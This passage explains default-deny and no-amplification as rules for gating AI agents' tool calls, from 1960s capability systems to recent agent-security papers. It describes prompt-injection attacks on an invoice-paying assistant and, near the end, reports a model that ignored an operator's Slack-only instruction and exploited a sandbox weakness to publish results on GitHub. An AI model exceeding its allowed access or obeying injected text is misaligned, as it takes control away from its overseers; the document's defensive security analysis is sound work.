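# Default-deny and no-amplification: two rules for gating the tool calls of AI agents

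## What do default-deny and no-amplification require?

Default-deny and no-amplification are two access-control rules for AI agents. An agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools in a loop until it finishes a task. To act, it proposes a tool call, naming a tool, such as one that reads a file or sends an email, and supplying the arguments. Under default-deny, a component outside the model refuses every proposed call that no policy entry explicitly permits. Under no-amplification, authority that an agent passes on, combines or carries forward never exceeds the authority it came from. Both rules come from the access-control and capability systems of the 1960s to 1980s.

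For example, an assistant might handle invoices in a company's accounts department. It has four tools: `read_mail` opens messages in the department's inbox, `read_file` opens documents, `pay_invoice` transfers money and `send_mail` sends messages. The head of accounts allows it to read the inbox and the invoices folder, pay suppliers on an approved list up to 5,000 euros per payment, and write only to colleagues.

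### The agent loop and the gate

Suppose a clerk asks an AI agent to pay the invoices that came in this week. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model the request and a description of each tool. The model returns a structured proposal, such as a call to `read_mail` with this week's dates. The proposal is only text, so nothing has happened outside the model yet. The harness passes it to the gate, the component that allows a call, refuses it or refers it to a person. The gate checks the call against the policy, a set of rules that the operator keeps where the model cannot change them. If the gate allows the call, the harness executes it and adds the result to what the model reads next. If the gate refuses, the model receives a notice of the refusal and may try something else, and the loop repeats.

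Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe the same cycle and argue for authorizing each call when the agent makes it. A broad credential that the agent received at the start does not show whether the clerk delegated this particular payment. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, counts seven places to intervene, from the forming of a plan to the writing of the audit record. The gate is just before the call takes effect, the last of these places where a system can stop an action without having to undo anything.

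The gate stands outside the model because the model reads the clerk's request and the suppliers' mail as one stream of text. A message might contain an instruction to forward all other open invoices to an outside address. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text in data that the model treats as an instruction. A gate that only checks whether the recipient is on the staff list never interprets the message, so the injected text can't change the result of the check. Even if the model tries to forward the invoices, the gate blocks the call. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes the model as providing intent and the gate as providing enforcement.

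That guarantee depends on complete mediation, the condition that every protected effect passes through the gate. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) specifies such a gate and bases its claim on the assumption that the agent framework invokes the check before each call. The policy also needs protection, and the design in *aiAuthZ* (2026) keeps it on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. Even a perfect gate governs only actions. It cannot stop the assistant from misreporting an invoice total to the clerk in its closing summary, because the summary is not a tool call.

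### The two rules in set notation

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, give both rules a compact form. Let $c$ be a tool call and $\mathrm{Req}(c)$ the set of effects it asks for, where an effect is a type of action together with the resources it touches. Let $P$ be the authority active at that moment, also a set of effects. Default-deny is then the condition that $c$ runs only if

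$$\mathrm{Req}(c) \subseteq P.$$

The alternative is a gate that has a list $F$ of forbidden effects and runs a call $c$ whenever it requires none of them, that is, whenever $\mathrm{Req}(c) \cap F = \emptyset$. The two gates differ on effects that nobody thought about. Suppose a software update gives the invoice assistant a fifth tool that exports the whole ledger. No one has permitted or forbidden this, so the gate with the forbidden list runs the export and the default-deny gate refuses it.

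The condition covers arguments as well as tool names. A payment of 4,200 euros to a listed supplier lies within $P$ and one of 5,200 euros does not, though both use `pay_invoice`. Similarly, in *aiAuthZ* an agent may hold the right to fetch web pages, but the gate still denies every fetch if the agent's list of permitted addresses is empty. *Before the Tool Call* extends the rule to gaps in the gate's own information, so the gate refuses a call when its type is unknown or a policy is missing, which engineers call failing closed.

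Not every gate for agents denies by default. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy language in which whoever writes a policy declares what happens to an action that no rule matches. The policy in the paper's own benchmark ends with "default allow", so it restricts a set of dangerous actions and lets the rest run.

No-amplification brings in a second set. The base authority $B$ is the set of effects that a user or operator granted at the start, and the rule requires that at every moment

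$$P \subseteq B.$$

Zhang and Zhang enforce this with a single operation. The gate intersects any proposed new active authority with $B$, no matter who proposes it. Only a new grant from the user can replace $B$.

Together the rules give a chain of inclusions, with one link that neither of them supplies. Write $\mathrm{Eff}(c)$ for what actually happens when the call runs. Then

$$\mathrm{Eff}(c) \subseteq \mathrm{Req}(c) \subseteq P \subseteq B,$$

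and no call has an effect outside the base. The leftmost link is an assumption about the tools. If a new version of `pay_invoice` also mails a receipt to the supplier, the gate has checked a payment and never seen the mail, which `send_mail` could not have sent. Zhang and Zhang prove the overall bound on condition that this link holds, that mediation is complete, that the gate is beyond the agent's control and that delegated authority stays within a user's grant. Their paper is a formalization. It contains no measurement of how often deployed systems meet those conditions.

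$B$ is a set of effects, and a list of tools is a poor substitute for it because of an old distinction between permission and authority. Permission is what a holder may do directly, while authority is everything the holder can bring about, including through others. Withdrawing a permission reduces authority only when no other route leads to the same effect. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, measured the gap on coding agents, using a catalogue of 599 outcomes such as deleting a file outside the workspace. One of the agents, OpenCode, has a Plan mode that restricts the main agent's use of the built-in file editor. Plan mode reached the same 537 outcomes as the ordinary Build mode, and none of them needed a person's participation in either mode. The agent in Plan mode still had a shell, a tool that runs arbitrary commands, and could hand work to helper agents that had one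 too. Gemini CLI, another coding agent, removes the shell in its own Plan mode, where the count was 76, against 552 in its other modes.

The invoice assistant also has this kind of gap. It has permission to write to colleagues. If one colleague's mailbox automatically forwards everything to a private address, the assistant's authority extends outside the company, even if its recipient list contains only internal addresses.

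### Why each rule needs the other

Default-deny checks a call against $P$ but does not check how $P$ was created. Suppose the assistant starts a helper agent to chase missing invoices, and the harness gives the helper a policy that permits mail to anyone. The gate correctly allows each message the helper sends because a policy entry explicitly permits it, but the assistant has gained, through its helper, a power that the head of accounts withheld. *DelegateGuard* (2026) therefore uses separate checks for what an actor may do now and what powers it may pass on.

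No-amplification has the opposite weakness. If $B$ contains every effect, then $P \subseteq B$ holds for any $P$, and the rule excludes nothing. Zhang and Zhang note that the guarantee becomes vacuous in sessions with unrestricted access. Real products come close to this. In the Full Access mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Chen and colleagues found that the assistant could bring about all 599 outcomes on its own, compared with 53% of them in the modes that involve a reviewer. A helper agent started in Full Access mode cannot do more than its parent, but that limit is useless. A narrow $B$ also achieves little if no gate checks calls against it.

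So the combined strength of the two rules depends on the choice of $B$. A permissive base weakens the guarantee, and a restrictive one interrupts useful work. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing $B$ and leave it to product presets, organizational policy or the rules of the task.

### Four things that "composed" can mean

Writers on agent security use "compose" for several different events, and a mechanism that handles one may not handle the others.

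The most familiar case is delegation, in which an agent hands part of its task to another agent along with some authority. No-amplification here requires attenuation, which means the agent can pass on no more authority than it has. A helper that extracts amounts from invoices needs `read_file` on the invoices folder but not `pay_invoice`. *DelegateGuard* requires the purpose, data labels, operations and sinks in the receiving agent's grant to each lie within those of the delegating agent's grant. A sink is a call through which data leaves or changes something. The number of further delegations allowed must also drop at each step.

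Subset tests alone do not handle authority that gets used up, such as a budget. If the head of accounts had set 5,000 euros as a total for the day, the assistant could start two helpers with 5,000 euros each. Neither helper's limit would exceed the assistant's, but together they could spend 10,000 euros. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires that the budgets of concurrent helpers add up to no more than their parent has left.

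Data can be combined without changing anyone's authority. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) gives an example in which one agent contributes the digits 12, another contributes 34, and a third joins them into the protected access code 1234. The invoice assistant can leak data through the reference line on a bank transfer, which the supplier will read. If the policy leaves that line unrestricted, the model can open one supplier's invoice with `read_file` and copy the prices into a payment to that supplier's competitor. Both calls lie within $B$, but confidential prices have left the company. Zhang and Zhang state that their bound covers single effects and not the information that flows between them. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, address the general problem, in which calls that each pass their own check violate the policy for the task as a whole.

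For this reason, Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping two separate graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other records where content came from and where it may go. The condition $P \subseteq B$ constrains the authority graph. For the content graph, a gate needs some record of what the data is and where it has been.

Composition also happens over time, because an agent and its task can change while a grant is still live. The agent may store new instructions in its memory or acquire a tool, or the task may move to a new stage. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that finishes testing and starts to push its code to a remote repository. The model, the harness and the list of tools have not changed, but the next call has very different consequences. Their framework lets $P$ shrink freely but grow only on specified evidence, and $P$ must always stay beneath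 $B$. They also hold that a grant should list the changes under which it stays valid and lapse on any other, because a change can matter even when $P$ stays beneath $B$. If the provider swaps the underlying model, for example, the reachable effects may be unchanged, but the user never approved the new agent.

The remaining case is combining policies or grants, which complicates the definition of $B$ itself. The two basic ways to combine them are intersection, where every policy must allow an action, and union, where one is enough. Tether's keyword for intersection is "require", which adds a policy that must also allow the action. Its keyword for union is "grant", which adds a policy whose permission suffices where no local rule has already decided. An intersection never permits more than any of its parts, whereas a union permits everything its parts permit, which is usually more than any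 one of them permits alone.

Suppose the head of purchasing separately allows the invoice assistant to mail order confirmations to suppliers. The model then proposes mailing a supplier a document from the invoices folder. This call needs permission to read the folder and to write to a supplier. The accounts grant allows only the first, and the purchasing grant only the second. A gate that checks the call against the union of the two grants lets it run, although neither manager permitted it.

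Zhang and Zhang block this by requiring the gate to attribute each call to exactly one grant, which must cover all of the call's effects. This stops the mail with the attachment, but the assistant can still open the document under one grant and type its contents into a message under the other. Over a whole run, their theorem bounds the effects only by the union of everything users have granted. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), which addresses authority combined through delegation, each grant also lists forbidden combinations of actions. When two grants combine, the result permits only the actions that both permit and forbids every combination that either forbids.

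"Never more than the base" is therefore incomplete until someone states whose grant the base is. If the base is the accounts grant, the assistant's authority grew when purchasing signed, but if it is the two managers' grants together, the authority has not grown. *SARC* (2026) considers a similar procurement case, with a requester, a manager and a finance department, and argues that designers must explicitly choose a rule for combining their consent. A system that silently accepts any one party's consent will make purchases that finance never approved.

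For the invoice assistant, $B$ is the authority that the head of accounts has granted it. A clerk's request can narrow that authority but not widen it. If a clerk may approve payments only up to 1,000 euros, and the company requires every payment to be within both the clerk's authority and the assistant's grant, then 1,000 euros is also the assistant's limit while it works for her.

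## Where do the two rules come from?

Both rules date from the mid-1960s, when engineers were building the first large time-sharing computers. These machines ran programs for many people at once, so one person's faulty program could destroy another's files. Default-deny began as advice to the designers of such systems, and no-amplification as a restriction on one instruction in a proposed operating system.

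### Permission rather than exclusion

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder list default-deny among eight design principles, under the name "fail-safe defaults": "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

Saltzer and Schroeder favor denying access by default because mistakes are then more likely to be noticed. Suppose a file system keeps a list of permitted users for each file, and a bug makes it skip the last name on every list. The person with that name can't open the file and complains, so somebody fixes the bug. Now suppose the system lists excluded users instead and has the same bug. The last excluded person can open the file, but nobody complains, because people don't ordinarily test whether they can open files they have no business with. The bug stays until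 somebody looks for it or exploits it. Saltzer and Schroeder add that the designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, and a default of no access protects those objects too.

A list of permissions can still fail by letting in someone it was meant to exclude. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, published by Saltzer in 1974, describes the access lists of Multics, a time-sharing system at MIT. Each file had a list of the people who could use it, and an entry could cover a whole project. To admit everyone on the Inventory project except Smith, the owner wrote one entry that gave Smith no rights and another that let the project read and write. Multics put the more specific entry first and applied the first one that matched. If the owner misspelled Smith's name, Smith matched the project entry and got in. Multics had once checked whether the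 people named in new entries existed, but its designers dropped the check because anyone could use it to find out who had an account. Any "everyone except" entry in a default-deny system creates the same risk of unnoticed access.

Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that denying access by default may no longer be sufficient for connected cars and planes. Denying access protects a confidential document, but it makes a car unsafe if a timed-out permission check blocks a braking command. For the invoice assistant, a wrongly refused payment usually means a late payment, so refusal is a sensible default.

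Three of the companion principles are especially hard to satisfy with AI agents:

- Complete mediation, a check on every access, needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, as Saltzer and Schroeder point out. They also distrust designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the rights may have changed since.
- Least privilege means that every program and every user works with the smallest set of rights that the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error.
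- Psychological acceptability means that the protection is easy enough to use that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

Saltzer cares about ease of use because users of earlier systems ignored or bypassed protection when it was inconvenient. An early version of Multics attached a common list to every file in a directory. One change to that list could affect each file differently, and people kept making mistakes with it. The designers replaced it with a starting list that the system copied into each new file, which was less flexible but easier to understand.

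Saltzer and Schroeder present all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules. If part of a design violates one, the designers should review that part carefully and make sure they have accounted for any trouble the violation could cause.

### A program that starts with nothing

No-amplification grew out of work on capabilities. In security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants a right to it. Levy (1984), in *Early Capability Architectures*, traces the word to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT. They designed a supervisor, the core of an operating system, for a computer that runs many programs at once. Each running program has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the program may do with it, for instance read it but not write to it. The program refers to objects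 by their position in the list, so it cannot name an object that isn't there.

A program can also start a subordinate program, which runs in what Dennis and Van Horn call an inferior sphere. The supervisor gives the new sphere an empty list. The parent then copies capabilities into that list with an instruction named `grant`, and can narrow them when it does so. For example, a parent that may read and write a segment can choose to grant only the right to read it. But the parent can't grant anything that its own list doesn't contain. The empty list implements default-deny, and the limit on `grant` implements no-amplification for delegation.

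Their main use for inferior spheres was debugging. A programmer could run untested code with only the objects it needed. If the code tried to use anything else, the supervisor suspended it and started an error handler in the parent. The restriction was meant to contain bugs, but it also works against attackers. Much later, signed tokens such as macaroons applied the same one-way narrowing of access between computers.

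The 1966 design also let a program cause effects that its own list did not cover. An entry capability let its holder call a procedure that someone else had created. The procedure ran with its creator's list, plus one capability that the caller passed in. Such a procedure could update a shared database for many programs that could not write to it directly. The caller's list did not grow, but the caller could now change the database through the procedure, whose code determined which changes were possible.

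### The compiler and the billing file

Such a procedure can go wrong even if its code is correct. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, kept in a directory called SYSX, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had also changed the compiler to record statistics about how people used the programming language in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory.

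The company's billing information was in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler had a home files license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

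Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could have refused to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused every file in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory. It could have refused the name (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have had to change the compiler each time a new one appeared. This last repair is a list of forbidden effects, and it doesn't block any harmful effect missing from the list.

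In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff gave the compiler its license. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

In their simplest form, the two rules don't prevent this. The license explicitly permitted the write, so a default-deny check allows it. The compiler used only rights it already had, so its own authority did not grow. But the user's authority did grow, because they could use the compiler to destroy a file that they could not touch directly. Checking every write against the user's rights alone would protect the billing file, but it would also stop the compiler from recording statistics, because the user has no right to write to (SYSX)STAT.

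Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own license, with no way to specify which one to use for a given write. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program switch between the two. But some applications needed more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file also kept getting longer, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

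With capabilities, the compiler writes statistics using its own capability for the statistics file, and writes debugging output using a capability the user passes it for the output file. A user who can't write to the billing file has no capability for it to pass on, and typing the file's name doesn't give the compiler access. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this property "no designation without authority". The tool calls of an AI agent usually lack it, because the model names a file or a recipient in text and the harness acts with its own rights, so a language model can easily become a confused deputy.

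Miller, Yee and Shapiro also point out that capability systems can divide rights more finely than access lists can. With access lists, somebody must keep track of everyone who might appear on a list, so in practice these systems give rights to people or to broad classes of programs. A capability system can create a new holder of rights at any moment, and that holder can be as small as a single object inside a program.

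### Permission and authority

Hardy's user had no permission to write to the billing file but had the authority to overwrite it. Miller's thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), made this distinction central to the study of capabilities. It is about separately written programs that people combine so they can cooperate, but that may damage one another in unforeseen ways. Predicting that damage requires knowing what each program can cause, not only what it can access directly.

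Suppose Alice's program may write to a file, and Bob's program may only send messages to Alice's. If Alice's program writes whatever it receives, Bob can put anything into the file. If it only adds Bob's text to the end, he can add text but can't erase any. If it ignores his messages, he has no authority over the file. Bob's permissions are the same in all three cases, but his authority depends on the code of Alice's program, which no list of permissions records.

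Programs often have much more permission than their job requires, partly because of how people pass them arguments. In Unix, the command `cp a.txt b.txt` copies a file by giving `cp` two file names. The program has to open the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. The command `cat < a.txt > b.txt` makes the same copy, but the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat` already open. `cat` could do this job without the right to open any files, but Unix gives it the user's full rights anyway.

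Miller defined the two terms informally. In *Permission and Authority Revisited*, Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) proposed formal definitions for a small programming language. They distinguish what a program can do now from what it might eventually be able to do. They also distinguish topological bounds, which depend on which objects have references to which others, from behavioural bounds, which take account of what the objects' code does. The second version of Alice's program is safe to give to Bob because of its behavioural bound. Operators usually can't rely on such a bound for an agent, because nobody can tell from a language model's weights which messages it will act on. An operator who wants a guarantee has to assume that the model might make any call its tools allow.

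### When amplification was a feature

Some designers of capability systems built amplification in on purpose. The best-documented case is Hydra, an operating system that Carnegie-Mellon University developed in the 1970s for a machine with up to sixteen linked minicomputers. Cohen and Jefferson (1975), in *Protection in the Hydra Operating System*, describe its capabilities as the name of an object together with a list of 24 rights, each present or absent. When a program stores a copy of a capability for another program to use, it can supply a mask. If $r$ is the set of rights in the original and $m$ the set in the mask, the copy has the rights

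$$r' = r \cap m,$$

which never exceed $r$. Ordinary sharing in Hydra therefore follows no-amplification.

Hydra needed an exception to support abstract data types. An abstract data type is a kind of object that other programs can use only through a fixed set of procedures. This keeps those programs from damaging the object's data or depending on how it is stored. One of Cohen and Jefferson's examples is a directory of files, which might contain a table that matches each file's name to a position in a list of capabilities. A user who could write to the table directly could scramble it, so the user's capability for the directory doesn't include the right to read or write its contents. But the procedure that looks up a file has to read the table, so it couldn't work if it were limited to the rights of the user who called it.

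Hydra solves this by giving the procedure an amplification template, which specifies an object type, a set of required rights $q$ and a set of new rights $n$. When a program calls the procedure and passes it a capability with rights $r$, the kernel checks that the object has the specified type and that $q \subseteq r$. If so, the procedure receives a capability for the same object with the rights $n$, which may include rights not in $r$.

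*The Hydra System* (Levy, 1984) describes a call that sends a message to a port, an object through which programs exchange messages. The user passes two capabilities, one for the port and one for the message. The procedure must record inside the port that a message has arrived, so the kernel amplifies the port capability. It checks the message capability and passes it on with the same rights. When the procedure returns, Hydra destroys the list of capabilities the procedure was using, and the user still has the same limited capability for the port.

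Hydra restricted amplification in two ways. First, only the holder of a capability for the type itself could create amplification templates, and Cohen and Jefferson expected that no subsystem would make them generally available. Second, amplification could not add certain rights. Levy names the right to modify an object and the right to keep a capability after the call has ended. A caller who removed the right to modify from a capability before passing it could be sure that even a trusted procedure would not change the object. In today's terms, no-amplification applied without exception to a small set of rights in Hydra, and the caller could decide when to use it.

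The first system to include Dennis and Van Horn's capability operations, a time-sharing system on a PDP-1 computer at MIT, supported such procedures without amplification. According to Levy, a subsystem there could hand out versions of its entry capability that differed only in a six-bit number. When a user presented one, the subsystem used the number to find the matching object among its own data. The subsystem already had full rights to the object, so the call didn't have to increase anyone's rights. However, it could distinguish only 64 objects this way, because the number had only six bits.

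The two designs give the user the same authority. Whether Hydra's procedure exceeds its base depends on whether the base includes the template. If the base includes it, the procedure already had a latent right to every object of that type, and a call only activates that right for one object. If the base is only the caller's rights, the procedure exceeds it. As with the two managers in the invoice example, someone has to decide whose grants count.

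Unix has a much blunter form of amplification, the setuid program. Normally a program runs with the rights of the person who starts it. If the program's owner sets the setuid bit on its file, it runs with the owner's rights instead. The standard example is `passwd`, which lets people change their own passwords. These are in a file that ordinary users can't write to, so `passwd` belongs to the administrator and runs with the administrator's rights. Its code has to make sure that each user changes only their own entry.

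Saltzer and Schroeder count Unix among the few advanced designs of their day that let users build protected subsystems of this kind. Hydra amplifies a procedure's rights to the particular object the caller has passed, but a setuid program has all of its owner's rights for every file it opens. Like the Tymshare compiler, a setuid program that opens files named by the user can therefore open one that the user has no right to.

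Unix therefore has a system call, `access`, that lets the program check whether the original user would be allowed to open the file. But the program opens the file in a separate step, and between the two steps the user can make the file name point to a different file.

### Intersecting the rights of all callers

Java, a programming language that Sun Microsystems released in the 1990s, took the opposite approach from setuid. Web browsers could load small Java programs, called applets, from sites that the user had no reason to trust. An applet could call Java's standard libraries, which had the right to read files, so Java had to prevent applets from using the libraries as confused deputies.

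Its solution was stack inspection, which reached its familiar form in Java 1.2 in 1998. The call stack is the record of which piece of code has called which, and each piece stays on it until it finishes. A policy gives every piece of code a set of permissions according to where it came from. Before a sensitive operation, such as opening a file, the runtime goes through the stack and checks every caller. Let $f_1, \ldots, f_n$ be the pieces of code on the stack, from the oldest to the newest, and $\mathrm{Perm}(f_i)$ the permissions of each. In the basic case, the operation needs a permission $p$ with

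$$p \in \bigcap_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Perm}(f_i).$$

If an applet without file rights calls a library to open a file, the intersection of their rights doesn't include the right to open it, so Java blocks the operation. Code can't gain rights by calling more privileged code, and privileged code loses rights when less privileged code calls it.

On its own, this rule has the same problem as checking the Tymshare compiler's writes against the user's rights. Suppose an applet asks a library to display some text, and the library has to read a font file to do so. The applet has no right to read files, so the library can't read its own font. Java therefore lets a library mark a section of its code with a call to `doPrivileged`. The runtime then stops its search at the library and ignores everything that called it. If $f_k$ is the most recent piece of code to have done this, the intersection runs from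 $k$ to $n$. The library must use `doPrivileged` only for operations that are safe for any caller, such as reading a fixed font file, and not for opening whatever file the applet names. The library regains only the permissions that the policy gave it, so `doPrivileged` is more limited than an amplification template.

Stack inspection also misses the influence of code that has already finished. Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control Based on Execution History*, give the example of a trusted program that asks an untrusted plug-in for the name of a temporary file and later deletes that file. The plug-in returns the name of a valuable file instead. By the time the trusted program deletes it, the plug-in is no longer on the stack, so the check does not consider its lack of rights. Abadi and Fournet proposed intersecting the permissions of all code that has run so far, with explicit operations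 to restore rights where this is too strict. An agent that reads a supplier's message and acts on it several steps later raises a similar problem, except that the message is not code and has no permissions to intersect.

Java's developers deprecated the Security Manager, which relied on stack inspection, in 2021 and permanently disabled it in 2025. In their 2021 proposal, they listed low use and the heavy work of maintaining it among their reasons, but they also described a problem with the intersection itself. If a library needs a permission, all code that calls it needs that permission too, unless the library uses `doPrivileged` carefully. Application developers therefore had to give their own code permissions that it never used directly, which violates least privilege.

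### What could be proved

While these systems were being built, theorists asked whether one could know in advance where a right might end up. Saltzer and Schroeder phrased the question as whether there is any way a user named O'Hara could access a file X. Answering it requires checking O'Hara's present rights, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make such changes, and so on.

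Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, made this precise. They describe a system as a table $A$ with a row for each subject, such as a user or a program, and a column for each object. The cell $A[s,o]$ contains the rights that $s$ has over $o$. The rules of the system are commands that test some cells and then change the table. One of these lets the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it:

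```
command confer_read(owner, friend, file)
  if own in A[owner, file]
  then enter read into A[friend, file]
```

Commands can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. The system is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that didn't already have it. Since owners share files on purpose, an analyst first excludes the subjects trusted to pass on the right.

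Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind. Their proof builds a table that behaves like a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each square of the machine's tape becomes a subject, and the symbol on the square becomes a right the subject has over itself. Further rights link each square to the next and mark the machine's state and position. Each step of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. A chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that decided safety would therefore also decide whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

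The result shows that no single method works for every system, but it may still be possible to prove a particular system safe. The difficulty depends on what the commands can do. If they can't create anything, the table has a fixed size and an algorithm can in principle try every possibility, though this may take far too long. If each command makes only a single change, safety is also decidable.

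No-amplification avoids the general problem because the gate intersects every proposed authority with the base, so nobody has to work out where a right could spread.

Restricting the rules also makes the question easier. The take-grant model, from the same period, represents a system as a network in which arrows show who has which rights over whom. It has only four rules. A subject with a take right over another can take any right that the other has, and a subject with a grant right over another can give it any right of its own. Subjects can also create new nodes and give up rights. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security*, studied networks in which every node is an active subject. They proved that a subject $x$ can obtain a right over $z$ exactly when some subject already has that right and a chain of take and grant arrows connects $x$ to that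 subject. An algorithm can check this in time proportional to the size of the network.

Surprisingly, rights can pass both ways between two nodes, whichever way the arrow between them points. Suppose an assistant has a take right over its helper so that it can collect the helper's results, and the assistant can read the payroll file but the helper can't. The helper can still get the right to read the file. It first creates a new node and gives itself take and grant rights over it. The assistant takes the grant right from the helper and uses it to give the new node the right to read the payroll file. The helper then takes that right from the node.

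This requires the assistant's cooperation, and the theorem assumes that every subject will cooperate if that helps the right to spread. That may be too pessimistic for human users, but it seems reasonable for agents that might follow instructions in a message. The theorem covers only the transfer of rights. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, added the transfer of information, in which someone with the right to read a file passes its contents to someone without that right. Miller's distinction between permission and authority is adapted from theirs.

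More recent proofs cover the hardware. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, replaces ordinary memory addresses with capabilities, each of which specifies a range of memory and what a program may do there. The processor keeps a hidden tag that marks a capability as genuine. A program can narrow a capability's range or remove permissions, but if it tries to expand either, the hardware raises an error or clears the tag, which makes the result unusable for accessing memory.

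Nienhuis, Joannou, Bauereiss and colleagues (2020), in *Rigorous Engineering for Hardware Security*, proved that this works for a complete CHERI instruction set. Bauereiss, Campbell, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-Enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture*, did the same for Morello, an experimental design by the chip company Arm. In both cases a computer checked the proof. Let $R(s)$ be all the capabilities that running code could reach from a state $s$, including those it could find in memory or derive from others. The property they proved is, in outline, that for any later state $s'$

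$$R(s') \subseteq R(s),$$

provided that the code has not crossed into another protection domain in between. This is no-amplification for arbitrary machine code, including code that an attacker has written.

Code crosses into another domain either through a hardware exception, such as an interrupt, or by calling a sealed capability. After an exception, the processor runs a handler with its own capabilities. A program can hold a sealed capability and pass it on but can't use it to read memory. Calling it unseals it and starts the code it points to, much as an entry capability did in Dennis and Van Horn's design. The new code may be able to reach memory that its caller can't. The proofs guarantee that control arrives at the intended starting point, but the code's author decides what it then does for the caller.

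## Why can an AI agent not police its own tool calls?

The systems of the 1960s to 1990s controlled programs that people had written in advance. With enough patience, Tymshare's staff could have read their compiler's code and found every place where it wrote a file. The operator of an AI agent has no comparable code to read, because the agent's next call depends on the model's weights and on all the text the model has received so far, some of it from strangers. The operator can add a sentence to the prompt that forbids payments to unlisted suppliers, and the model will usually comply, but that sentence is only part of the model's input, and other parts can outweigh it.

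### What changes when a model is the caller

Conventional computers can keep instructions apart from data. A processor can mark a region of memory as data so that it never runs as code, and a database can accept a query separately from the values a user typed into a form. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from universities and companies including Google and Nvidia, points out that language models have no equivalent. The harness joins the operator's rules, the clerk's request and the supplier's mail into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text a model processes. Developers can put markers around the mail and train the model to ignore instructions between them, but persistent attackers have repeatedly got past such markers.

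Complete separation would also make agents less useful. An agent that reads a manual to learn how a tool works has to follow some of what the manual says. Separation would not stop every attack either. A forged invoice with the wrong bank account number contains no instruction, and the attack works if the model copies the number into `pay_invoice`.

The account number is a string, not an unforgeable capability, so it looks the same whether the model found it in the list of approved suppliers or in a forged email. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes the result as a confused deputy, because if the harness runs any well-formed call, the untrusted model supplies both the action and the evidence that the action is authorized. Checking the format of the arguments doesn't help, since the attacker's account number is also valid.

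The harness could replace account numbers with short labels for approved suppliers, so the model can't name anyone else's account. But the model would still choose among the labels based on what it has read, and one of the suppliers may be dishonest.

Tracing each argument to its source isn't enough to fix this, as Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AIRGuard*. The model can correctly copy an email address from a genuine document even though no one has authorized a message to that address. They call this failure "authority confusion", meaning that the agent treats a suggestion in its data as permission to act.

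Agents also make their plans at run time. The developer of a phone app knows roughly what the app will do, so the phone can present a list of permissions when the user installs it. An agent might pay invoices one day and investigate a disputed bill the next, so a list written in advance would have to cover everything it might ever need. Mellafe Zuvic objects that letting the model propose its own permissions for each task is circular, because an injected instruction that corrupts the tool call could corrupt the permissions too.

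Finally, agents respond to refusal differently from ordinary programs. When an operating system denies an ordinary program access to a file, the program does whatever its author wrote for that case, often printing an error and stopping. An agent reads the refusal as more text and makes a new plan. This is useful if somebody has moved the invoices folder, but it also means the agent may search for a way around the gate.

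OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, used inside the company, that often kept trying when it reached a restriction. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that blocked outside access, and published the results.

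Saltzer and Schroeder worried about permissions granted by mistake, which go unnoticed because few people test for them. A persistent agent does test for them, so such a mistake may not stay harmless for long. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as a possible attacker of the gate, much as an operating system has to withstand any request from a hostile program.

### One check for three causes

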